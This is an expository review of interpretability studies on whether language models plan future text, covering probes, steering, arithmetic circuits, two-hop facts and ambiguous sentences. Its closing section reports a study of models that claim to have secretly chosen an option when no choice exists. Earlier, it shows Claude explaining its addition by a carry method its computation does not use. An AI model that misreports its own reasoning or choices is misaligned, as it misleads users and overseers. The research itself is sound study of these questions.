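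### Reading a whole response from its prompt

Some researchers have looked for coarser information about the text to come. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues trained probes on a model's activity at the prompt to predict six properties of the response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- the animal that appears in a story
- the option chosen after an explanation
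- whether the answer to a hard question is correct
- whether the model's verdict on a statement matches the facts

The probes beat chance on all six. They also worked, though less well, on a second dataset for the same task, so they had not just learned the quirks of one set of prompts. The researchers compared model sizes on two properties, response length and the choice of animal, and for both, the probes did better on larger models within each family.

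Dong and colleagues then tracked two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, through the response. The probes were accurate at the start, less so in the middle and more accurate again toward the end. The researchers interpret this as a plan for the whole response, followed by a stretch of word-by-word writing and then a final phase in which the outcome becomes clear. But they trained the probes at the prompt and applied them to later positions without retraining, so the dip may only mean that the model encodes the same information differently once it is writing.

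They also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The probes' predictions correlated with the true lengths, but the models' own estimates barely did. The researchers conclude that models encode more about their plans than they can report. A simpler explanation is that each probe had learned from many examples how long its model's answers usually are, while the model had received no such feedback.

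Hanna and Ameisen responded to the result about story animals with their patching experiment. Patching in activity from another prompt's last token seldom made the model introduce that prompt's animal. Their probes scored about as well on Llama-3 8B as in the original study. On the Qwen-3 models, F1 was near 0.6 for the 8B and 32B versions and below 0.5 for the rest.

The replacement covered every layer, so it determined even the first token of the continuation. Yet the animal stayed the same in more than 70 percent of cases, even in Llama-3 8B, which responded more than the other models and was the only one in both studies. The probe evidently relied on information at that position that has little effect on which animal the model writes.

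Hanna and Ameisen also point to the wording of the stories. In one, Mia and her father are polishing their car when "a small, curious fox" runs into the garage. A kitten or a squirrel could also be small and curious, so the words before "fox" do not prepare for it. Even if the model had chosen "fox" in advance, this would be only forward planning.

Their reply covers only one of the six properties. Length and the number of reasoning steps might behave differently, because a model could hardly write a well-proportioned answer without some estimate of how much it has to cover.

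The way transformers work limits all these results. The activity at the end of a prompt is the same every time the model processes that prompt. If random sampling then produces a fox in one story and an owl in the next, that activity could have encoded the odds of each animal but not which one would appear. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always produces the same story from a given prompt, and they acknowledge that it may not capture what happens under sampling. Sampling many stories per prompt would show how much of the choice the prompt leaves open.

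### The next paragraph

A paragraph break is a natural place to look for a plan because the model has finished one point and is about to start another. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) saved Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the token for a blank line and tried to recover the next paragraph from them. In one method, they inserted the activations into an otherwise empty context and let the model generate text. In the other, they used a linear map to convert the activations into a vector that SONAR, a separate system, could decode into text.

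For comparison, they also gave the model the first few tokens of the real paragraph with no earlier context. With five tokens, its output scored 0.50 for similarity in meaning. The two decoding methods scored 0.43 and 0.55, compared with 0.20 for an empty context and 0.82 when the model rewrote the paragraph with the full text before it. Decoding the activity at the break therefore recovered about as much of the paragraph's meaning as giving the model its first five tokens.

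The decoded text matched the original's subject much better than its details. With the linear map, 76 percent of paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3 percent shared moderately specific details with the original. When the activity was inserted directly, the corresponding figures were 43 and 15 percent.

One would expect this if the activity mainly encoded the topic of the whole document. Neighbouring paragraphs usually share a topic, so a decoder could match the subject of the next paragraph without any information about its specific content. The empty-context baseline doesn't control for this. A fairer baseline would be text decoded from a different break in the same document.

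Another experiment avoids the problem by changing the topic at the break. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture. They decoded the activity at each token near the break and compared the results with the second paragraph. Averaged over 20 pairs, the similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model plans fairly little in advance and mostly forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches that paragraph.

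That would resemble the way Qwen-3 retrieves a rhyme near the end of the line, but the method is biased toward this result. Activity from the middle of a sentence about blockchain will make the model finish that sentence, even if the activity also contains the next topic. Showing that the next topic is absent would require a probe trained specifically to find it.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the entire text from the newline after the prompt. The subject matched at least moderately in 54 percent of cases, but only 24 percent of the outlines shared even minimal detail with the real one. The prompts already gave a title and a rough list of topics, so the subject match is little evidence of planning. The researchers call the evidence at this scale weak and leave open whether the model uses the information their decoders find.

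### Steering stories toward a word

Hanna and Ameisen used interventions to test whether the features found in a minority of Qwen-3's couplets for specific upcoming words, such as "night", could also make a model prepare for a word in unrhymed text.

They took 100 openings of 5 to 15 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and let the models continue them with the features at three, five or seven times their original strength. Then they checked three things:

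1. *Does the target word appear?* A program checked this.
2. *Is the text coherent up to that word?* Claude Sonnet judged this. It agreed with human ratings on 80 percent of a sample, and most of its errors were incoherent texts that it had accepted.
3. *Did the words before it adapt?* The researchers judged this by hand for 100 outputs per model that had passed the first two checks.

Steering often produced the target word, and did so more often in larger models. Coherence was not clearly related to model size. When the output was coherent and contained the word, larger models were more likely to have adapted the phrase before it. However, even in the 14B model, which did best, only about 10 percent of outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted the phrase before it.

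In one story about Mia's walk, the model normally wrote "She saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "night" feature strengthened, it wrote "She saw a cat in the night". Steering toward "dream" produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream" and "American dream". Too much steering made the model insert the word where it didn't fit or repeat it over and over.

Of these examples, "recurring" is better evidence than "in the", because few nouns other than "dream" commonly follow it. "In the" can precede almost any place or time, so it allows "night" but doesn't single it out. The regeneration test that Maar and colleagues used for couplets could measure the difference.

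Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features work by promoting familiar phrases that end in the target word, though they are highly uncertain. The model would then be planning one phrase of two or three tokens at a time. This would also explain why noun features from the "a" or "an" task seldom lead the model to write an article before the noun, since "an accountant" is a much less fixed phrase than "in the night". The experiment also shows only what a model can do when someone supplies a target. It doesn't measure how often a model forms its own target while writing a story.

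### Does training on several tokens at once increase planning?

If models plan little in prose because training asks only for the next token, a different training objective might change that. In multi-token prediction, the model has to predict the next *k* tokens from each position, and training minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log P_i(x_{t+i}\mid x_{\le t}),$$

where $P_i$ is the prediction for the token *i* places ahead. Ordinary training is the case *k* = 1. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a version in which the model learns this way but still writes one token at a time. A small extra layer for each distance adapts the activity, and all distances share the same output layer.

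There is good reason to expect multi-token prediction to have an effect, because it trains each position to predict later tokens directly. In ordinary training, a position benefits from information about later tokens only indirectly, when a later position attends to it. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) credits the method with better results on reasoning benchmarks and in graph-based planning. It also warns that better behaviour doesn't guarantee consistent internal states, because the model may have learned shortcuts.

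The extra prediction layers are in effect probes that the developers train together with the model, so later tokens should become easier to decode whether or not the model uses those tokens to choose its words. For prose, measuring how easily later tokens can be decoded would therefore be misleading. A useful test would compare two models that differ only in *k*, inject the same target word into both, and count how often the preceding phrase changes to fit it.

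*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* takes the opposite view of ordinary training. It cites a theoretical result that next-token training is equivalent to training a model of whole sequences, and argues that models therefore learn to plan at that level. It says this planning falls short in use because people's prompts differ from the model's own writing, and that it shifts as the model's own text accumulates. But the equivalence is about the probabilities an ideal model would assign. It doesn't require the model to represent any particular continuation internally, so it can't show whether a model has chosen a later word.

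Even if multi-token prediction does increase planning, predicting a fixed number of tokens, *k*, limits how far ahead that planning can reach. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) points out that long documents will exceed any fixed horizon. It suggests training models to look ahead at several scales at once, such as phrases, sentences and sections.

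## Parallel routes to a single answer: addition and two-step facts

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "95" to the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The example shows how several computations can run in parallel in one forward pass and contribute to the same output. It can't show backward planning, because the model writes the answer immediately, without any earlier words that it could choose to lead up to it.

A model might have memorised a huge table of sums, or it might add the digits from right to left and carry, as children learn to do at school. Lindsey and colleagues found a different method in the attribution graph, with two main routes:

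- The size route works with rough values. Features for adding "something near 57" activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The last-digit route ignores size. Features for numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the last digit and an estimate that is off by less than five are enough to determine the answer. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1, and the size route doesn't need a carry because it estimates the sum of the full numbers.

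Each route has a feature in the middle that responds to a combination of the two numbers. The researchers call these "lookup table" features, since they resemble entries in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason for this extra step. A transcoder feature is active when its total input exceeds a threshold, and the two numbers contribute to that total separately, say *u*(*a*) and *v*(*b*). It follows that

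$$[u(1)+v(4)]+[u(2)+v(3)]=[u(1)+v(3)]+[u(2)+v(4)].$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If the feature adds a separate contribution from each number and activates when the total exceeds a threshold, it will also wrongly activate for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because these pairs use the same four contributions and at least one of their totals must exceed the threshold. Features for particular pairs avoid this problem, and a later feature can combine all the pairs with the same result.

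Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the features for "ends in 6". This weakened the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact, and the model output 98. That looks like the original tens digit followed by the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the exact digits may be partly luck. The better evidence for separate routes is that the suppression mostly weakened only one of them.

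### The same lookup feature in a journal citation

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text without a written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 to 39 minutes. The feature was active where the model predicted that the period would end at minute 45.

Another text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model predicted 1995 as the year. This is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9.

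This is good evidence that the feature performs a step of addition and doesn't just recognise prompts that look like sums. The graph doesn't show how the model determines that a citation calls for addition, and the researchers leave that question to future work.

### The schoolbook explanation

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also drew a graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before.

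Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned its method for adding through training on the answers. The model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5. But the graph shows no carry, though it could have missed one.

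### Texas, and a shortcut past it

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model works out the state and then recalls its capital, but also uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

In the longer route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals, and these combine with the "Texas" features to promote "Austin". In the shortcut, "Dallas" features promote "Austin" directly.

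Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals and hardly changed the "Texas" features. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model no longer answered with a capital.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses multiple-choice questions about capitals to show that suppression alone can be misleading. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The neurons were about equally active on every question, so the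 model relied on them, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

The swap to another state is therefore more informative. Lindsey and colleagues found "California" features using a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. The researchers had to inject the new features more strongly in some other swaps, where those features did not stand for a US state.

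The swap shows that the intermediate step can determine the answer, but not how much the shortcut normally contributes. An experimenter could set the "Texas" features to zero without adding another state's features and measure how much of the probability of "Austin" remains.

### Why two routes are not two candidates

The addition routes don't each propose an answer. "Near 92" fits several numbers and "ends in 5" fits many more, but only 95 gets strong support from both. In simplified form, the score of a number *n* is

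$$s(n)=s_{\text{size}}(n)+s_{\text{last digit}}(n),$$

and the model doesn't have to compare complete answers to find the highest total. This differs from what researchers claim about "rabbit" and "habit", either of which could end the line by itself.

Anthropic's researchers had expected to find parallel routes like these in the carrot couplet, and Gemma 2 2B seems to have produced "habit" in roughly this way. A model can use such routes to improvise a word that has to both rhyme and make sense, so finding them is not evidence of planning.

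"Texas" and "Austin" aren't alternatives either, because "Texas" is a step toward "Austin". An intermediate result can still compete with the final answer for the next token. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Claude correctly completes with 27, the features for 4 + 5 also raise the score of "9". The small models that Yavuz tested sometimes answered with the intermediate result, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. But the two results compete only for the next token, and none of these experiments shows that a model represents two complete continuations.

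### Addition in open models: rules, circles and digits

Studies of open models agree that several computations contribute to a sum, but they differ on what each computation does. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a "bag of heuristics" in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers were enough to explain most of the model's behaviour on a given operation. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range.

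The researchers removed the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on problems that the rule covers, and less on other problems. This agrees with the finding in Claude that approximate and exact rules combine, but it suggests many small contributions rather than two routes.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the same task as rotation. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, a number's representation combines a straight line with positions on several circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* has the coordinates

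$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),$$

so numbers that differ by *T* share a position. Adding *b* means turning further around the circle, like the hand of a clock. With the four periods in their model, 36 + 59 would look like this:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

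The circle with period 10 has the same function as Claude's last-digit route, and the one with period 100 can serve as the size route. The period-100 circle would be enough in principle to identify any sum below 100, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. The period-2 circle helps to tell neighbours apart because odd and even numbers are on opposite sides of it.

To test whether the models use these shapes, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in only the part of a number's activity that fits the line and circles. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the matching sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the whole activity. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they warn that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses.

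In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons for that step in Llama 3.1 8B. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18 splits into clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for one period. Setting all 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP lowered it only to 86 percent. Removing just the two neurons for odd and even sums shifted the model's predictions on questions about months toward neighbouring answers.

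The model also uses these neurons for months, weekdays and hours. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied activity from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer "14" (or sometimes "114"). Claude similarly uses a lookup feature to date a journal volume.

However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their usual size to steer the answers. For this reason, Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the study, calls the account compelling but incomplete in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

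Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) describe the method most like schoolbook addition in *Modular Arithmetic*. They found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. In one example, they replaced the activity of a model's units neurons during 347 + 231 = 578 with activity from 261 + 512 = 773, and the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such replacements changed only the intended digit in 51 percent of additions for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds.

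The main experiments avoided sums with a carry, so they don't test the difficult part of 36 + 59. In a separate test, the researchers took the units activity from a sum that does carry. This usually changed the units digit without adding 1 to the tens, so the model must handle carries elsewhere. That fits Claude's method, in which the size route handles the carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that probes could read both the carries and the sum almost perfectly by layer 19, but this doesn't show how a model uses the carries.

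These accounts overlap. A neuron that is active for even results could count as a heuristic, part of the circle with period 2, or part of the units group. Baeumel and colleagues argue that many heuristics may be fragments of the digit groups. The studies differ more in their estimates of how much of the model is involved. The digit groups in Llama 3 8B cover about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in the layers studied, while Feucht and colleagues attribute most of one layer's work to 28 neurons. But the studies used different criteria for including a neuron, so these numbers aren't directly comparable.

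Tokenisation also affects which digits a model computes together. Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it has to compute all the digits at once. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues found that, just before Gemma writes the hundreds digit, a large group of neurons represents the hundreds and a smaller one the tens, but they found none for the units. They suggest that the model needs the tens only to check for a carry. If so, it looks one digit ahead, much as Qwen-3 looks ahead to "accountant" to choose "an".

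### Two-step facts in open models

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for intermediate steps in 18 tasks. They used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activity directly into token scores. When Llama 3 3B had to give the Spanish word for an antonym, the English antonym usually appeared in middle layers before the Spanish one. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared, even when the model answered correctly.

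Most examples clearly fell into one group or the other. In 82 percent, the intermediate word either reached the top two in some layer or never entered the top ten. This split is compatible with the Dallas example, where both routes were active on one prompt, because a visible intermediate step doesn't rule out a shortcut alongside it, and the lens can miss a step that the model represents in another form.

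*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) gives more direct evidence that two routes can work together. It studied facts that change over time, such as a person's position or sports team, and found one route that passes through the subject and one that is direct. In cases where at least one route noticeably helped the right answer, both did 42 to 66 percent of the time. Weakening the route through the subject did not strengthen the direct one, so the direct route doesn't seem to be just a backup.

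Unlike a shortcut, a two-step route works only if the steps happen in the right order. The model passes through its layers only once, so it has to retrieve "Texas" early enough for later layers to look up the capital. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that models often retrieve the intermediate fact but later layers fail to use it. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), models trained on artificial facts could combine two of them only if the linking entity had already served as a link in training.

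Larger models are better at combining two facts they know, but they still often fail. On four of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model failed in 72 percent of the cases where it knew both facts, and the 405-billion-parameter model failed in 39 percent.

Yavuz looked for such steps in the neurons of three small models. One question asked about the villain of *The Lion King*, which requires getting from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. While the models processed this question, Yavuz copied in the activity of 12 neurons from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba". Across all the two-step questions tested, the models then began their answer with the intermediate entity (here, Simba) in 26 of 32 cases, and never did so when the 12 neurons were chosen at random.

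This intervention makes the model stop at the intermediate fact, whereas the swap from Texas to California carried a new intermediate fact through to a new final answer. Copying activity from an unrelated two-step question also made the right answer less likely, so part of the effect is disruption.

All 12 neurons together made the model prefer the intermediate entity in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two groups with no neurons in common could each produce that preference alone. This shows redundancy, but not necessarily two routes, because both groups may feed the same later computation.

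## Several possible continuations held at once

Parallel candidates such as "rabbit" and "habit" exclude each other, unlike the two routes by which Claude adds 36 and 59, which lead to the same answer. The weakest evidence for such candidates is that a model gives a sizeable probability to several answers. The evidence is stronger if an experimenter can find an alternative in the model's activity that the model doesn't go on to write, and stronger still if removing that alternative changes what the model does.

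### One prompt, several tasks

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of several tasks in a single prompt. One prompt contained additions with the sums written in digits, English, French or Spanish, 20 of each in random order, and ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52, 13, 11 and 22 percent, leaving about 2 percent for all other outputs.

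The researchers tried four such mixtures on three large models. For every mixture, each model typically gave noticeable probability to the correct answers of at least two tasks, though the shares were seldom equal. Models can do this without training on mixtures. A small GPT-2 model had trained only on single-task prompts, with tasks such as returning the second or the sixth of eight characters. When half of the examples in a prompt called for the second character and half for the sixth, it gave each answer a probability of about 50 percent.

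To spread its probability this way, a model has to compute at least the beginning of each answer. It doesn't have to compute the rest. The probability of an answer with the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ after a prompt *c* is

$$P(y_1\mid c)\,P(y_2\mid c,y_1)\cdots,$$

and the model works out each later factor only once the earlier tokens are in the text. A high probability for the Spanish sum therefore doesn't show that the model represented the whole Spanish number at the arrow.

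Xiong and colleagues also prove that a transformer with seven layers and *K* heads in each attention layer can perform *K* tasks at once. In their construction, separate heads apply every task to each example, and the model marks the tasks whose results match the example's answer. It then averages each task's marks across the examples and uses the averages to weight the tasks' answers to the final query. If three quarters of the examples are additions, the sum gets three quarters of the weight. The researchers designed the model's parameters themselves, so the proof does not show that training produces such a transformer.

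Their experiments on Llama-3 8B come closer to what trained models do. They extracted "task vectors", which capture the task that a set of examples calls for. The vector from a mixed prompt lay between the vectors of the separate tasks, roughly in proportion to the mixture. When the researchers patched in

$$\lambda V_1+(1-\lambda)V_2,$$

a blend of two task vectors, the model gave probability to both tasks' answers. It also gave more to irrelevant answers than it did with a real mixed prompt, so blending explains only part of the effect. And the blend is of tasks, not answers. A vector halfway between "translate into German" and "translate into Italian" needn't contain either translation.

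### After the first token

Once the program has picked a first token, the model usually continues with one task and drops the others. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse". It is what one would expect of a model that infers the task from the text, because the new token $y_1$ is further evidence:

$$P(\text{task}\mid c,y_1)\propto P(y_1\mid \text{task},c)\,P(\text{task}\mid c).$$

If the first token is a digit, the tasks that write sums in words become very unlikely. A token that fits two tasks can leave both possible. For example, suppose the examples copy either the first or the second number, the query is "37@35", and the model writes one digit at a time. After it writes "3", both 37 and 35 are still possible answers.

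The collapse affects what the model is likely to write next, but later positions can still attend to the activity at the arrow. Models that reason in vectors may avoid the collapse because they don't have to pick a token at every step.

### Paths that the model doesn't write

Output probabilities can't show whether a model represents a complete alternative. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, researchers looked for one in the activity of small transformers that they had trained on artificial grammar, path puzzles and web text. They reduced the activity to simple codes:

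1. For each prompt, they collected the activity at all positions in every layer except the last.
2. A trained encoder compressed this activity into one vector and replaced it with the nearest of a fixed set of learned vectors. The number of that vector is the prompt's code. A decoder had to reconstruct the original activity from it, so the code had to keep some of the information.
3. Other encoders produced codes for whatever the researchers wanted to compare with the prompt, such as the final-layer activity at a later token.
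4. The researchers counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated their mutual information:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Mutual information is zero if the two codes are independent and rises the more one code narrows down the other. *Normalised* mutual information divides it by the largest value in the same experiment, so the top value is always 1. Normalised values can be compared within an experiment, but they aren't an absolute measure of planning.

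For grammar strings, the normalised value fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In the path puzzles, where the prompt lists the connections in a graph and the model writes a path from start to goal, the value stayed high along the path. In short puzzles, the prompt's code was more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first. For web text, the earlier activity most informative about the next token was mainly in the late layers and the latest 16 tokens.

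They tested for alternatives only in the path puzzles. Each puzzle had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, and no two of these shared an intermediate node. For the puzzles that a model solved, the researchers divided the prompt's mutual information with the correct path that the model did not write by its mutual information with the decoy:

| Puzzles | Model trained to predict | Unwritten path ÷ decoy | Accuracy |
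|---|---|---|---|
| Short | The next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long | The next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The ratio was always above 1, so the activity carried more information about the unwritten correct path than about the decoy. The lack of shared nodes can't explain this, because activity that represented only the written path would rule out that path's nodes equally for the other correct path and the decoy.

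Even so, the model may not use the information about the second path. To find any path, it has to separate connections that lead to the goal from those that don't. Both correct paths are made of connections that lead to the goal, so information about the second could be a by-product of finding the first. The model could mark every node from which it can reach the goal and follow one of them, without comparing two paths.

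The ratio is also an average over many puzzles. If the model represented only one correct path at a time but occasionally wrote the other, its activity would still carry information about unwritten paths. The researchers changed nothing inside the models, so their results can't rule out either possibility.

### Two readings of one sentence

The opening "After the politician signed the bill" has two readings. "The bill" can be what the politician signed, in which case a comma can follow, or the subject of a new clause, in which case "was" can follow. Linguists call sentences with this kind of ambiguity garden-path sentences, because readers tend to follow one reading until a later word rules it out.

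Earlier studies had found signs that language models represent both readings of an ambiguous sentence. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) sampled completions of ambiguous openings, counted how many fitted each reading, and concluded that models can track several readings in parallel, but its evidence came only from outputs. *Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022) compared GPT-2's internal activity directly and found an ambiguity at the verb "lit" that the probability of the next word didn't reveal.

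Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders and interventions to find features that influence the choice between the two continuations, mainly in Pythia-70m, a very small model. Some of these features respond to objects and favour the comma, while others respond to subjects and favour "was".

On the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. Unlike the average for the path puzzles, this one shows that both readings were present together, because the two shares could not add up to more than 100 percent if each sentence activated features for only one reading. Probes that read grammatical structure from the activity also gave both readings some probability in every layer.

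To test the features, the researchers set the subject features at "bill" to a high value and the object features to zero, and adjusted the end-of-clause features to match. This moved the model's preference from a comma to "was". In sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", the opposite change moved its preference from "was" to a full stop. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

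So the features for both readings can influence the next word. But the experiment weakened one reading while strengthening the other, and it set the strengthened features to about five to seven times their average activity. It therefore doesn't show what the less likely reading contributes at its normal strength.

There is some evidence on that point. The researchers had selected the features by estimating how much the model's preference would shift if they set each one to zero, and they found features that pushed in opposite directions in the same sentences. These were estimates for single features, though, and the features they found reproduced the full model's preference poorly. A more direct test would remove all the features for one reading and add nothing. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets out a protocol for swapping concepts in which one version only deletes the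 original concept, another only adds the new one, and a third does both.

Hanna and Mueller's result is still the best evidence here that a model represents two alternatives at once and that both affect its output. But the alternatives are readings of words already in the text, and the measured effect is on the next token. A model could produce this effect without having selected any later word.

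The features that influence the next word also seem to matter little when the model later answers questions about the sentence. Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma 2 2B complete garden-path sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and asked whether the boy had fed the chicken. The model answered most questions correctly, but almost none of the features behind its answers had influenced its next-word predictions. Changing those earlier features barely affected its accuracy. Hanna and Mueller also leave open whether models recognise that the two readings exclude each other.

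### Questions with several correct answers

When a user asks for three cities in China, naming one city doesn't rule out the others, but the model should name each only once. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answer such questions about cities, songs and films. Llama answered the question about China with Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

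Yan and Jia found that the MLPs in the middle and late layers raise the scores of all three cities at every step, including those the model has already written. From about layer 28, attention lowers the scores of the cities already written, and the MLPs lower them further.

Guangzhou therefore gets support two answers before the model writes it. This doesn't necessarily mean the model plans to put it third. Guangzhou is also a correct first answer, so the model may be considering it for the current position each time. The researchers examined only lists in which all three answers were correct, and only the answers in those lists, so other Chinese cities may also have received support without being written.

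Yan and Jia also cut the attention from the last token to the earlier answers. This showed that the MLPs use those answers both to suppress repeats and, more surprisingly, to promote new answers. The experiment tests the influence of cities already in the text, not of a city the model has yet to write. To test the latter, one could suppress "Shanghai" while the model is choosing its first answer and see whether Shanghai still comes second. If it does, the model can work out its second answer later without having represented it from the start.

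These results come mainly from the logit lens, which can be unreliable in early layers. The researchers also used only one prompt template for each model and type of question.

### Steering while the answer is open

A written chain of reasoning can also lead to different answers. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 sometimes went abruptly from low to high confidence in a final answer after a single token. The method is to go back to each token of a finished text, try other likely tokens there, let the model complete the text many times and count the final answers.

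Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used the method on Llama-3.2 3B in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* In one problem, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10 percent profit, and the model had to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a 3 percent profit, but the model wrote "loss" partway through and ended with a 3 percent loss.

The researchers steered the model toward "3% profit" from each token onward. This worked fairly well up to the word "loss" and almost never after it. Across the tokens of this solution, steering success correlated with the probability that the model would give the profit answer without steering (*R* = 0.57).

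They suggest that steering works best while a model still has other paths available, but the model may not have been representing those paths. The steering vector supplied the profit answer, and the researchers had computed it from late positions, where the text probably already contained the final answer. After "loss", the text itself also makes a profit answer less likely, so steering has to overcome the text as well as any commitment inside the model.

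Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the distribution of final answers from Llama's activity at a single token. They trained comparison probes on a different model, Gemma-2 2B, while it processed the same text. The error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.11 with Llama's activity and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, and Llama's activity added a little more. The comparison used ten problems.

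*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar readout of how settled an agent's next action is. The readout's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, but a baseline that used only length reached 0.64. Skipping part of one layer changed the action in up to 29 percent of cases. This intervention doesn't aim to produce a specific action, so it can't show that the model already held a particular alternative.

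### Choosing without saying so

A chatbot asked to think of a number and keep it secret may reply that it has done so. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this claim with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten options.

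The models' answers can't have reflected choices made earlier. Every run had the same text up to "DONE", and therefore the same activity, so if one run then names option 3 and another names option 7, the difference must have arisen after that point. Identical activity could include a single favourite option, but that wouldn't produce such a spread of answers.

The same models stayed consistent with a secret choice once the text contained one. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they gave it about 99.9 percent of the probability. When random sampling had picked an option and the text recorded it, they later favored that option in about 99 percent of cases.

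The spread of answers is evidence about output probabilities, but it doesn't show what the model represented at "DONE". Even if the model had not chosen one option by then, it was not necessarily holding ten at once. It may start comparing the options only when the user asks.

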